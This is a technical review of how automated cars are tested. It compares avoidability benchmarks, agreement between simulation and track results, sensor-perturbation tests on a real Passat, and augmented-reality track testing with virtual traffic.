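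The model driver notices a cut-in once the other vehicle has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

In the cut-in at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m during the 1.15 seconds between the driver noticing the cut-in and starting to brake. It shrinks by another 5.5 m while the brakes build up, which reduces the closing speed to 7.7 m/s, and by a further 7.7²/(2 × 7.6) = 3.9 m under full braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m at the moment of noticing the cut-in.

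In clear air, the automated car collides only at gaps below 16.25 m. The model driver would crash at all of those gaps too, so none of the collisions count against the car. In the fog, the car collides at gaps below 24.25 m. The model driver would avoid a collision at gaps down to 21 m, so the car's collisions between 21 and 24.25 m count against it. At 22 m, for example, the car hits the dummy at 22 km/h, while the model driver would avoid it with about a metre to spare.

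The calculation assumes that fog doesn't affect the driver. If it delayed the driver by 0.8 seconds as well, the driver would need 29 m and none of the car's collisions would count. But a careful driver would probably have slowed down in the fog. At 15 m/s instead of 20, the delayed driver would need only about 13 m. A tester therefore has to decide whether the model driver starts at the car's speed or at a speed that suits the conditions.

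Other published figures give different limits for the same cut-in. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a simpler UN rule with a shorter reaction time. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses reaction times that vary around an average of 0.92 seconds.

| Benchmark | Delay before braking | Braking | Shortest avoidable gap |
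|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler UN rule | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² | 11.8 m |
| 2023 method, average reaction | 0.92 s | 6 m/s² | 17.5 m |
| UN competent and careful driver | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² after build-up | 21 m |

A collision at 14 m would count against the car under the simpler UN rule but not under the other two benchmarks. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, written for the newer UN regulation, does not presume that any one approach is better and asks manufacturers to explain the one they use. An outside tester should also explain its benchmark, and should choose it before the first run.

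The competent and careful driver model may be too lenient. Olleja and colleagues tested it on 38 real cut-ins in which human drivers had narrowly avoided crashing by braking, and it crashed in three of them. The model also can't steer, so a collision counts as unavoidable even if the next lane was empty.

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) counts a simulated collision as avoidable if, at any point in the last two seconds before impact, the car had room to steer away (5 m of free space to the side) or enough distance ahead to stop. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*) + 1.5 m, where *v* is the car's own speed and *a* is its deceleration, set at 6.5 m/s². About 60% of the collisions their method caused were avoidable by this test, but the share was 40% under one policy for the car's speed and 80% under another. The test includes no reaction time, and the researchers describe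 its thresholds as rules of thumb.

Avoidability is harder to judge when the opponent reacts. A tester can replay the opponent's recorded path with the model driver in place of the car, as Olleja and colleagues did with their real cut-ins, but a reacting opponent would have taken a different path against a different driver. *FREA* (2024), a method for generating dangerous traffic, instead limits the opponent during the run so that the tested car should always be able to avoid a collision. *SaFeR* (2026) warns that overly cautious limits make the scenarios too easy. Guo and colleagues applied no avoidability test, so their near-100% collision rates at the junction may reflect the opponent's behavior more than the cars' performance.

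## Do failures found in simulation recur on the track?

A tester who runs the same case in simulation and on a track can get four combinations of results.

| Simulation | Track | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | The simulated failure recurred |
| Fail | Pass | False alarm: the failure may exist only in the simulator |
| Pass | Fail | False confidence: the simulation hid a real failure |
| Pass | Pass | The simulated pass held |

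A simulated failure that does not recur on the track is a false alarm. It wastes some track time, but the track run corrects the mistake. False confidence, where a system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, is more dangerous. Testers with few track runs use them on cases that look dangerous, so they rarely check simulated passes, and the failure can stay hidden until a car meets the same situation on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms in its review of 235 studies of the reality gap, the difference between simulation and reality.

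### A pedestrian who stops halfway

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and physical runs of a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They scanned part of the site with lidar and cameras to build a detailed copy for the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on.

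The scenario was written in Scenic, a programming language that lets the tester give a value as a range instead of a single number. The pedestrian always walks in a straight line at 1 m/s. Three values vary: how long after the car sets off the pedestrian starts walking (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 m) and how long they stop (1 to 3 seconds). The track crew could set up any simulated case from its three numbers.

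The safety rule required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's centre throughout the run. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper and 0.95 m from its side. A pedestrian at the limit is therefore about 40 cm from the bumper, or about 1.5 m from the side, so a car can break the rule without nearly hitting anyone.

The search tool VerifAI drew 1,294 cases from these ranges and simulated them. About 2% broke the rule, and these failures followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases for the track: two failures, three marginal passes that lay close to failures, and two robust passes surrounded by other passes. They left out another group of failures that had long starting delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

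The car was a Lincoln MKZ with a lidar and three cameras, running version 3.5 of the Apollo driving system. A motor and pulleys pulled a soft pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day doing the runs, 23 of which appear in the results.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
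| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginal pass | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Robust pass | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on simulated passes, 93.3% were safe. The exception was a very near miss, in which the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, measured between centres. The simulation had predicted 5.85 m, and in two other runs of the same case the car stayed more than 5.7 m away.

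Fremont and colleagues replayed Apollo's internal data to find out why the car behaved unsafely. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The researchers attributed the other four unsafe runs to the planner, which switched between giving way and going first. A black-box tester would have seen only the car braking and then creeping forward.

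They also measured how closely the simulator could reproduce a track run. They simulated each of four track runs five times, using the dummy's timing from the recordings. The largest deviation between the real and simulated paths averaged 5 to 11, on a scale that combines metres and seconds. The five simulations of each run also differed from each other by 1 to 4 on the same scale. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or the connection between the two programs.

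### What 23 runs can show

These percentages are very uncertain. With five failures in eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of simulated failures that recur is 24% to 91%. With one failure in 15 runs, the interval for false confidence is 0.2% to 32%. Both intervals are too narrow because the calculation assumes independent runs, but the runs are repeats of only seven cases.

A mismatch also doesn't prove that the simulator is wrong. One of the two cases that failed in simulation broke the rule in two of its four track runs, so no single simulated result could have matched all four. If a case fails half the time in both settings, one simulated run and one track run will disagree half the time, even with a perfect simulator. At a failure rate of 20%, they will disagree 32% of the time. The tester has to repeat the case in both settings and compare the failure rates to tell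 chance from a real gap. Track results also vary because testers cannot reproduce weather and light exactly, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out.

Even a low rate of false confidence can leave many failures undetected, because simulated passes are so common. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases failed and 1,268 passed. If the track rates held for all of them, about 16 of the simulated failures would recur on the track, but about 85 of the simulated passes would fail there. Most of the car's track failures would then be in cases it had passed in simulation.

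That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since two-thirds of the track runs for simulated passes used marginal cases, and the only failure that simulation missed was among them. Naziri and Stocco based their search tool on a similar idea, that near misses in simulation indicate failures nearby, but they evaluated it in the CARLA simulator. All five track runs of robust passes also passed, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

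### A model car and its twin

Stocco and colleagues could do far more physical runs because their 1:16 scale car and its track cost only about $500. The track was 11 m long and 52 cm wide, and the car drove at up to 5 km/h with no traffic. They built a virtual twin of the track from a photograph and matched the simulated camera to the real one in height, field of view and frame rate. Three published neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, steered the car from its camera images. Before the perturbations began, each network drove 50 laps both in simulation and on the physical track without leaving the track.

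The researchers applied 19 kinds of image corruption, including blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness, at five severities. With three networks, this gave 285 pairs of laps, each with one virtual and one physical lap. Another 36 pairs tested an attack that digitally added a pattern to the camera images to push the steering to one side. This was a white-box attack because calculating the pattern required access to the network.

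Under corruption, the car completed a similar number of the 285 laps cleanly in simulation (88) and on the physical track (79), but often not the same laps. Of 86 simulated passes that the researchers compared with the physical results, 25 failed on the track. This failure rate ranged from 1 in 19 for the Epoch network to 16 in 37 for DAVE-2, so a rate measured on one driving system is a poor guide to the rate on another.

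About 18 tests that failed in simulation passed on the physical track, judging by the published counts, which differ slightly from table to table.

| | Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | Stocco and colleagues, model car under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures that recurred | 5 of 8 (63%) | About 181 of 199 (91%) |
| Simulated passes that held | 14 of 15 (93%) | 61 of 86 (71%) |

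How each team chose its test cases may explain much of the difference. Stocco and colleagues tried every corruption at every severity, and the most severe ones probably make a camera-only network fail in any setting. Such cases raise the share of failures that recur on the track, but they don't show that the simulator is accurate near the limit between passing and failing.

The researchers report nearly 60% agreement, counting pairs in which both laps had the same severity score. The score depends on how badly the car left the track and how early in the lap. The physical lap scored worse in 27% of the corruption pairs and the virtual lap in 15%. Two laps can both fail with different scores, so agreement on pass or fail was higher, at roughly 85% by the counts above.

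The deliberate attack worked better in simulation, causing failures in 32 of 36 virtual laps but only 22 of 36 physical ones. No physical lap scored worse than its virtual counterpart. Chauffeur failed eight of its 12 virtual laps and none of its physical laps. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier, which makes a precisely calculated pattern less effective. They conclude that testers can reliably study such attacks in simulation alone.

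Testing 36 pairs with one type of attack is too little evidence for that conclusion. The researchers also trained one copy of each network on virtual images for the simulator and another on real images for the physical tests, so some of the differences may come from the networks rather than the simulator. A manufacturer simulating a production car would run the same software in both settings.

### The same search in two simulators

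If simulators were close to reality, they would also be close to each other. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) checked this with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing a driver-assistance system that warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake.

The researchers kept the scene as simple as they could. A car drove along a straight road with no buildings or shadows, and a pedestrian crossed from the right. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. In each simulator, the algorithm ran 40 times, for 150 minutes each time, and produced 400 dangerous cases. A case counted as a violation if the system had not detected the pedestrian and the car and pedestrian collided or nearly did. They then ran each simulator's cases in the other.

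| Simulator used for the search | Violations found | Violations that recurred in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

About two-thirds of the violations found in PreScan, 151 cases, did not recur in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of them, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, and in the other 45 the system detected the pedestrian. Conversely, 38 cases in which the system had detected the pedestrian in PreScan became violations in Pro-SiVIC. A tester using only one simulator would have seen no sign of a problem, because both produced a similar number of violations.

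Engineers would also draw different explanations from the two simulators' results. Most violations in PreScan involved a fast car, while the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of those in Pro-SiVIC. The only pattern common to both was that every case with the car at 72 km/h or more ended in a violation.

Borg and colleagues did not test a real car, so they can't tell which simulator was more accurate. They recommend using more than one. A failure that appears in two simulators is probably a better candidate for the track than a failure that appears in only one, but both simulators may share the same error. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with a physical test.

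### Where the mismatches come from

Simulated sensor data can differ from real data in ways a person would hardly notice. In the GoMentum study, the simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and the camera images were computer-generated. Either difference could change what a neural network detects.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) later separated the effect of sensor data from the effect of vehicle movement. Using a similar small car on indoor tracks with obstacles, they tested a network that steered from camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor.

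| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems, easy course | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced failures that did not recur on the track and missed others that occurred there. For the camera network, it was wrong in every run on two of the three courses. To find the cause, the researchers drove the real car on the hard course while feeding the camera network simulated images. It failed all five runs, as it had in full simulation, so the images caused the failures, not the simulated steering or motor. For the other system, they bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions. All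 eight real runs then succeeded, which showed that the four earlier failures were due to perception.

Errors in vehicle dynamics were also large. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one. Its turning radius was 45% too small to the left and 14% too small to the right. The simulator did not reproduce the real car's uneven steering. These errors did not explain the wrong verdicts above, but dynamics probably matter more at road speeds. The simulated braking distance was 12% too short, which was only 2 cm for the small car. The same percentage error in a 25 m stop from 72 km/h would be 3 m, so a test that ends in a collision on the track could pass in simulation.

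Small features of the site can also matter. At GoMentum, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model the effect of a slight uphill slope. The real car's starting position also varied with errors in satellite positioning. When the researchers tried to start a simulation from the position recorded on the track, Apollo failed to drive, so they had to move the simulated car slightly.

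Timing errors are harder to see. Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator, so its reaction time to the same scene could differ. In the cut-in example, an extra 50 milliseconds before braking moves the limit by half a metre. Borg and colleagues found that about one message in five from Pro-SiVIC never reached the warning system, and ran each case 20 times to keep this from affecting their results. The small-car experiment ran the driving software on the same workstation in every setting, which made the comparison fairer but removed any timing error that a different onboard computer would have caused. Only two of the 235 studies in the 2026 review worked on reproducing the timing of computer hardware.

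The last source of error is the dummies and the people who trigger them. Fremont and colleagues wanted the dummy to start when the car reached a set distance, but their equipment did not support this. Instead, someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. An error of half a second would put the dummy half a metre out of place. In simulation, one of the two failure cases had broken the safety rule by only 27 cm, so a timing error alone might have changed whether the car broke the rule on the track.

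Even a perfectly timed dummy follows its programmed path when the car creeps towards it, whereas a pedestrian might step back, speed up or wave the driver on. Simulated pedestrians also differ between simulators. The default pedestrian in PreScan was a man who swung his arms, and in Pro-SiVIC it was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter. A failure that recurs with a dummy shows that the simulation matched the track, but the simulation may still differ from a real street.

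### Realism and validation since 2025

Simulated images have become more realistic since the 2020 and 2021 studies. Developers now use generative AI to make computer graphics look like photographs, or rebuild real scenes in 3D from recorded drives. The 2026 review covers work published since 2018 and includes 41 studies that used such methods to generate or alter sensor data or scenes. Other researchers have used machine learning to simulate the vehicle itself. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (2025) describes learned models of small cars, meant to reproduce the cars' movements more accurately than equations do.

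A simulator can produce realistic images and still give the wrong test result. A large improvement in image quality may not change how the driving system behaves, while a small timing error can change the result of a test that is close to the pass/fail limit. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 107 of the 235 studies compared sensor data or perception, but only 26 reported collision rates and eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. A learned simulator may match recorded drives closely and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path, which many attacks try to make it do.

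Regulators and rating bodies have begun to ask for evidence that a simulator is good enough. According to the same review, UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any conclusion beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP's virtual tests also require physical checks, but they allow the simulated car to have idealised perception. Such a simulation can help check braking and steering decisions, but not whether a sticker or fog would stop the car from detecting a pedestrian. The review lists measurable criteria for an acceptable gap between virtual and physical results as future work. It also notes that updating the simulator or the driving software can make earlier comparisons out of date.

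The reviewers call for shared collections of matched simulated and physical runs that report all four outcomes and separate routine cases from those near the limit. Outsiders can rarely tabulate these outcomes from existing work, since 80% of the studies released no data, code or other material.

A convincing table would need more track runs than the GoMentum study had. The earlier 59-run test can show that fewer than 5% of simulated passes fail on the track, if each run checks a different, randomly chosen pass. Testing routine and near-limit cases separately in this way would take 118 runs and cost about $32,000 at Mcity's non-member rates. Some near-limit failures are likely even if the simulator is accurate, so a tester would learn more about those cases by repeating fewer of them and comparing their failure rates in simulation and on the track.

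## What happens when a real car's sensor data are disturbed as it drives?

In their July 2026 Passat study, Lambertenghi and colleagues tried all 72 perturbations on recorded data and on the car's own computer, then drove the car with the 56 that ran fast enough. At the highest severity, 15 of the 36 camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 lidar perturbations made the car fail. The tests on recorded data only roughly predicted which ones would.

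### One car, one street, two driving systems

The camera system is a neural network based on DAVE-2, one of the steering networks that Stocco and colleagues tested on their model car. It turns each image directly into a steering command. The researchers trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives on the test street. The network only steers, and the car always drove at 20 km/h, so it couldn't avoid a parked car by braking.

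The lidar system is Autoware Mini, a small Python version of Autoware. It removes the laser points that fall on the ground, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. A planner chooses a path around the boxes, and a controller steers along it. The perturbations could hide obstacles or create false ones, but they did not affect the car's position estimate, which came from a satellite and motion-sensor unit that was accurate to about 2 cm and that the researchers left undisturbed.

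The tests took place on a public street, not a closed track. The street is 450 m long, with a 30 km/h limit, three bends, no lane markings and parked cars that partly block the lane. It is a more natural setting than a mock town and avoids the cost of track hire. At Mcity's non-member rates, the 119 runs with disturbed data would have cost about $32,000. But the researchers couldn't stage a cut-in or send a dummy into the road, and the parked cars changed from day to day. They did the camera runs in quick succession on one day and the lidar runs on another, so differences between the two systems may partly reflect differences in the parked cars.

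The public setting also makes some verdicts less certain. The results table lists 37 collisions, which the paper defines as contact with fixed obstacles such as parked cars. The Passat is unlikely to have hit parked cars that often on a public street. Someone in the car probably took over just before contact, in which case what counted as a collision depended partly on that person's judgement.

### Replacing the live data

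The car's programs exchange data through ROS, open-source robotics software in which one program publishes data on a named channel and others read them. During a test, a perturbation program read the camera's channel, altered each image and republished it with the original format and time stamp. For lidar, the program altered the data before they reached the perception stage, as a diagram in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) shows. Some lidar perturbations changed only the points on particular objects, which the program first had to locate in the undisturbed data.

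The researchers use "vehicle-in-the-loop testing" to mean disturbing a real car's sensor data as it drives. In their earlier small-car study, Lambertenghi and colleagues used the term for tests in which a real car received only simulated sensor data.

Camera perturbations had five severity levels and lidar perturbations had three. To set the camera levels, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the level just before that point as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. The camera levels therefore have no physical unit and don't correspond to measured amounts of bad weather, and severity 3 of blur is not comparable with severity 3 of snow.

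### 33 and 200 milliseconds

The recordings contain 30 camera images and five lidar scans per second. A perturbation program therefore has 33 milliseconds to alter an image, or 200 to alter a scan, before the next one arrives. With a slower program, the car would steer by an old view of the road and might crash because of the delay rather than the fog. In *FaultGene* (2026), a hardware-in-the-loop study, sensor data that arrive too late count as missing.

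Before driving, the researchers dropped the perturbation programs that ran too slowly. Five camera perturbations exceeded the time limit: fog, rain, zoom blur, one type of noise and a filter called phase scrambling. Adding fog took 288 milliseconds per image, during which the car would travel 1.6 m. The road tests therefore do not cover fog or falling rain for the camera system, two of the conditions an auditor would most want to test.

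Eleven of the 31 lidar perturbations were too slow to apply while the car was driving. Going by the published timings, these include all six detailed models of snow, rain and fog. The slowest took an average of 36 seconds per scan, long enough for the car to drive 200 m. To keep weather in the tests, the researchers wrote simpler versions that took less than 4 milliseconds. These delete points using the distance formula described earlier and add false points near the car.

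The simpler versions did not have the same effect as the detailed ones. On the recordings, the lidar system detected 77% of objects in the simple fog, compared with 88% and 95% in the two detailed fogs. In the simple snow it detected 89%, more than in two of the three detailed versions (35%, 43% and 96%). The car failed at every severity of the simple fog and rain, but this doesn't establish how it would perform in real fog or rain.

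Programs within the limit still add some delay. The slowest lidar perturbation used while driving took up to 193 milliseconds, in which time the car travels about 1.1 m. *ADPerf Investigating and Testing Performance in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) treats delay in the perception stage as critical to safety in itself. Delay alone probably didn't cause most of the failures in these tests, because the car still passed with a perturbation that cut regions out of the scan and took up to 180 milliseconds. A run with delayed but otherwise unaltered data would have tested this better.

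### Starting at the highest severity

The researchers started each perturbation at its highest severity. If the car completed the route, they went on to the next perturbation. If it failed, they reduced the severity one level at a time until the car completed the route or no levels were left. This took 119 runs, about half of the 240 needed to test every level of every perturbation.

The published results, which add up to 122 runs rather than 119, include 72 failures. Bisection would have found the same limits in 120 runs with 40 failures if the car had given the same result each time at a given severity. Stepping down suited the camera tests, where most perturbations were harmless, better than the lidar tests, where most caused failures.

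Both methods assume that a car that passes at severity 5 would also pass at lower levels. The offline results cast some doubt on this. For about a quarter of the camera perturbations (ten of 42 by the paper's count, though it lists only 41), the steering error did not rise steadily with severity. For three of these, the error stayed nearly flat. An overlay of dark edges caused less error as severity rose, while a zigzag pattern and simulated lightning caused the most error at a middle severity. The car passed with the dark edges, zigzag and lightning at severity 5, so the researchers never drove it at the levels that had caused the most error offline.

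An irregular offline result doesn't always lead to an irregular result on the road. On the recordings, simulated smoke disturbed the steering most at severity 4, but the car passed at 4 and failed at 5. The zigzag pattern had so little effect at any level that it probably hid no failures. Still, three extra runs at the levels with the worst offline error would have removed most of the doubt.

Chance is a bigger problem, because if a perturbation makes the car fail half the time at severity 5, the car still has an even chance of passing the first run, and the researchers would not have tested that perturbation again. The car passed at the highest severity under 21 camera perturbations, with one run for each.

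### How well did the recordings predict the failures?

For the camera, the offline score is the mean squared error,

(1/*n*) × Σ (*s*ᵢ′ − *s*ᵢ)²

where *s*ᵢ is the steering-wheel angle, in radians, that the network chose for image *i*, and *s*ᵢ′ is its choice for the altered image. A score of 0.10 means a typical difference of √0.10 = 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees. For lidar, the main score is the share of originally detected objects that the system no longer detects.

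The researchers compared these scores with the road results using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the cases in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Offline steering error had a correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64), and lost lidar detections had a correlation of 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61). Errors in the detected objects' positions had no clear relationship with failure.

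The researchers also compared the five worst cases in each setting, where a case is one perturbation at one severity. The two lists shared no camera cases and two lidar cases. The camera result is weaker evidence than it seems, because with one run per case, a failure rate can only be 0 or 100%, and 36 camera cases tied at 100%. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose five of them.

Grouping the 36 camera perturbations by their average offline error makes the recordings look more useful.

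| Offline steering error | Perturbations | Failed at the highest severity on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 12 | 9 |
| Middle | 12 | 4 |
| Smallest | 12 | 2 |

The six perturbations with the largest errors all failed at severities 3, 4 and 5. A tester limited to 18 runs who used them on the half with the larger errors would have found 13 of the 15 perturbations that caused failures. Recordings can help a tester decide which perturbations to drive first, but a tester can't use them to establish that a perturbation is safe.

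Offline scores were less useful for lidar. One method of thinning out the laser points removed a quarter of the detections without causing a failure, while another removed only 3% of them but caused collisions at two of the three severities. The researchers noticed that detected vehicles sometimes vanished and reappeared from one scan to the next, which an average over many scans hides. The offline score also counts only lost objects, so it would miss any false obstacles created by noise.

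The two systems failed in different ways.

| Type of failure | Camera system | Lidar system |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic steering at the start | 12 | 0 |
| Turned too much | 12 | 0 |
| Turned too little | 5 | 5 |
| Collision | 7 | 30 |
| Left the road on a straight | 0 | 1 |

The camera network's errors directly affect the steering, whereas the lidar system's planner can usually follow a smooth path, even if that path leads into a car the system has not detected.

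Part of the mismatch between recordings and the road is unavoidable, because a recording can't respond to the system's commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that offline scores often penalise valid alternatives to the recorded driving. A better score might still help. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared driving systems' published scores on recorded data with their published scores in simulation. The distance between the planned path and a human driver's path had no significant correlation with simulated driving performance. A score that combined collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90, but across only eight systems and without perturbations.

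### A mild filter and heavy raindrops

The blur-type filter that caused a late collision, compared earlier with simulated raindrops, was a high-pass filter. It keeps edges and fine detail in an image and removes broad areas of light and dark.

| | High-pass filter | Simulated raindrops |
|---|---|---|
| Typical steering difference offline | 18° | 51° |
| Largest steering difference offline | 76° | 217° |
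| Road result at severity 4 | Pass | Not tested |
| Road result at severity 5 | Collision after 96% of the route | Pass |

The filter's offline error was almost the same at every severity, so the recordings gave no sign that the car would pass at severity 4 and crash at severity 5. In the run that ended in a collision, the car stayed about as close to its reference line until the last few metres as it had in the run it passed. It would have passed again if the camera route, which was at most 380 m long, had ended some 15 m earlier. There was only one run at each level, so the difference may also be due to chance or to how someone had parked.

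The raindrops probably did less harm than their score suggests, because mean squared error ignores an error's duration and direction. A perturbation that makes the steering twitch left and right can score the same as one that pulls it steadily towards the parked cars. At 20 km/h, a wrong command that lasts for one image affects only 19 cm of travel, and the next command may correct it. A steady error is more dangerous, even if it is small. If the road wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees of steering wheel and the axles are 2.8 m apart, a constant error of 18 degrees at the steering wheel would move the car about 1.5 m sideways over 20 m unless the network corrected it.

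### Retraining for rain, glare and mud

The researchers then retrained the camera network, adding a copy of every original training image with a randomly chosen perturbation and severity. They tested the original and retrained networks alternately over the full street, running each one three times under each of five natural disturbances, with no software perturbation.

| Condition | Original network, routes completed | Retrained network, routes completed |
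|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for any single condition is weaker. If the two networks were equally good and three of their six runs succeeded, all three successes would fall to the retrained network one time in 20. Even 12 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22%.

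It is less clear that the perturbations themselves caused the improvement. The retrained network learned from twice as many images, and the researchers did not train a third network on as many ordinary images. In their earlier simulator study of driver assistance, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that similar retraining raised the success rate from 42% to 78% in rain and from 14% to 57% in fog. The rate also rose from 64% to 78% in normal weather, so some of the gain may have come from more training.

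The raindrop runs also show that simulated perturbations can make a network look more robust than it is. The original network passed with simulated raindrops at the highest severity but failed all three runs with real ones, after 35% to 61% of the route. The runs with real raindrops used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference.

Artificial weather is a better substitute for some real conditions than for others. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They measured how strongly the networks' performance on artificially altered images correlated with their performance on photographs taken in real bad conditions. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 for night imitated by changing the brightness. Artificial weather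 can apparently be good enough for training but not accurate enough to measure an operational limit.

### Where on the street the car failed

The failures clustered at particular places. With camera perturbations, the car tended to fail at the start, around the middle of the route and near the end. With lidar perturbations, most of the collisions happened early on. How harmful a perturbation appears therefore depends partly on where the bends and parked cars are. The car would probably have failed less often on a straighter street and more often on a narrower one.

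The researchers had also trained the camera network on this same street. They collected the training data in autumn and tested in winter, with different cars parked along the kerb, but the bends and buildings were the same. On an unfamiliar street, the network might have failed at lower severities, or without any perturbation. The study also did not test a second vehicle, a higher speed, a junction or a pedestrian crossing. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 2.5 times as far during each brief loss of detection, and its stopping distance would increase by an even larger factor.

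## Can a real car be tested among virtual traffic?

The Passat researchers could not stage hostile traffic on a public street, but a tester with an empty track can generate it in a simulator. The real car brakes and steers on the track, but the vehicles it responds to are simulated, so hitting one does no damage. This is a form of vehicle-in-the-loop testing that many researchers call augmented or mixed reality.

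### A train that existed only in the simulator

Liu and Feng (2019), in *Development of an Augmented Reality Environment for Connected and Automated Vehicle Testing*, built an early version at Mcity with a Lincoln MKZ. Their system repeated these steps about ten times a second:

1. The real car measures its position by satellite and broadcasts it by radio.
2. A traffic simulator moves a virtual copy of the car to the same place on a digital map of the track. It also matches its traffic lights to the real ones.
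3. The virtual vehicles move, reacting to the copy as they would to any other car.
4. Roadside radios send the real car each virtual vehicle's position and speed, in the format that real connected cars use.
5. The car's software adds these vehicles to its surroundings and plans its next move.

In one test, the MKZ stopped at Mcity's railway crossing for a virtual train. In another, a virtual car ran a red light as the MKZ was about to turn left on green. The MKZ stopped if the two cars would have reached the intersection of their paths within three seconds of each other, and otherwise drove on. The simulator released the virtual car when the MKZ reached a set point, so the researchers could repeat the test under the same conditions. At GoMentum, by contrast, someone had to trigger the dummy by hand.

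### Object lists and blended images

The form of the feedback determines which parts of the driving system the test covers.

| What the car receives | What the test bypasses | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
| List of virtual objects | Sensors and perception | Prediction, planning, control, brakes and tyres |
| Fully simulated sensor data | Real sensors and the real scene | Perception of simulated scenes, and all later stages |
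| Real sensor data with virtual objects added | The sensors' response to those objects | Perception against a real background, and all later stages |

In their small-car study, Lambertenghi and colleagues blended virtual obstacles into both camera images and depth data. For the depth data, their program compared the real and virtual distances at each pixel and kept the shorter one, so a near object hid a distant one. For the camera, it drew the obstacle over the real image without this check, so a virtual pedestrian standing behind a real parked car would appear in front of it.

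Liu (2023), in *Development of an Integrated Augmented Reality Testing Environment*, blended virtual vehicles into the camera images on a 4 km highway loop at another Michigan track. The program used the car's position and the camera's calibration to calculate where each virtual vehicle should appear, then adjusted the lighting to match the scene. It could also add rain, snow or fog.

According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, blended data reproduced real failures better than full simulation or a real car fed only simulated data. But they tested indoors with stationary obstacles, and motion-capture cameras located the car 100 times a second. Keeping a moving virtual vehicle in the right place is harder on an outdoor track.

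### Hostile traffic without the damage

A virtual vehicle has no body, so the tested car can drive straight through it. A program detects the collision by comparing the two vehicles' positions, and the next run can start without a crew reassembling a soft car. The real car can still be damaged if it swerves off the road to avoid a virtual one, so someone has to be ready to take over.

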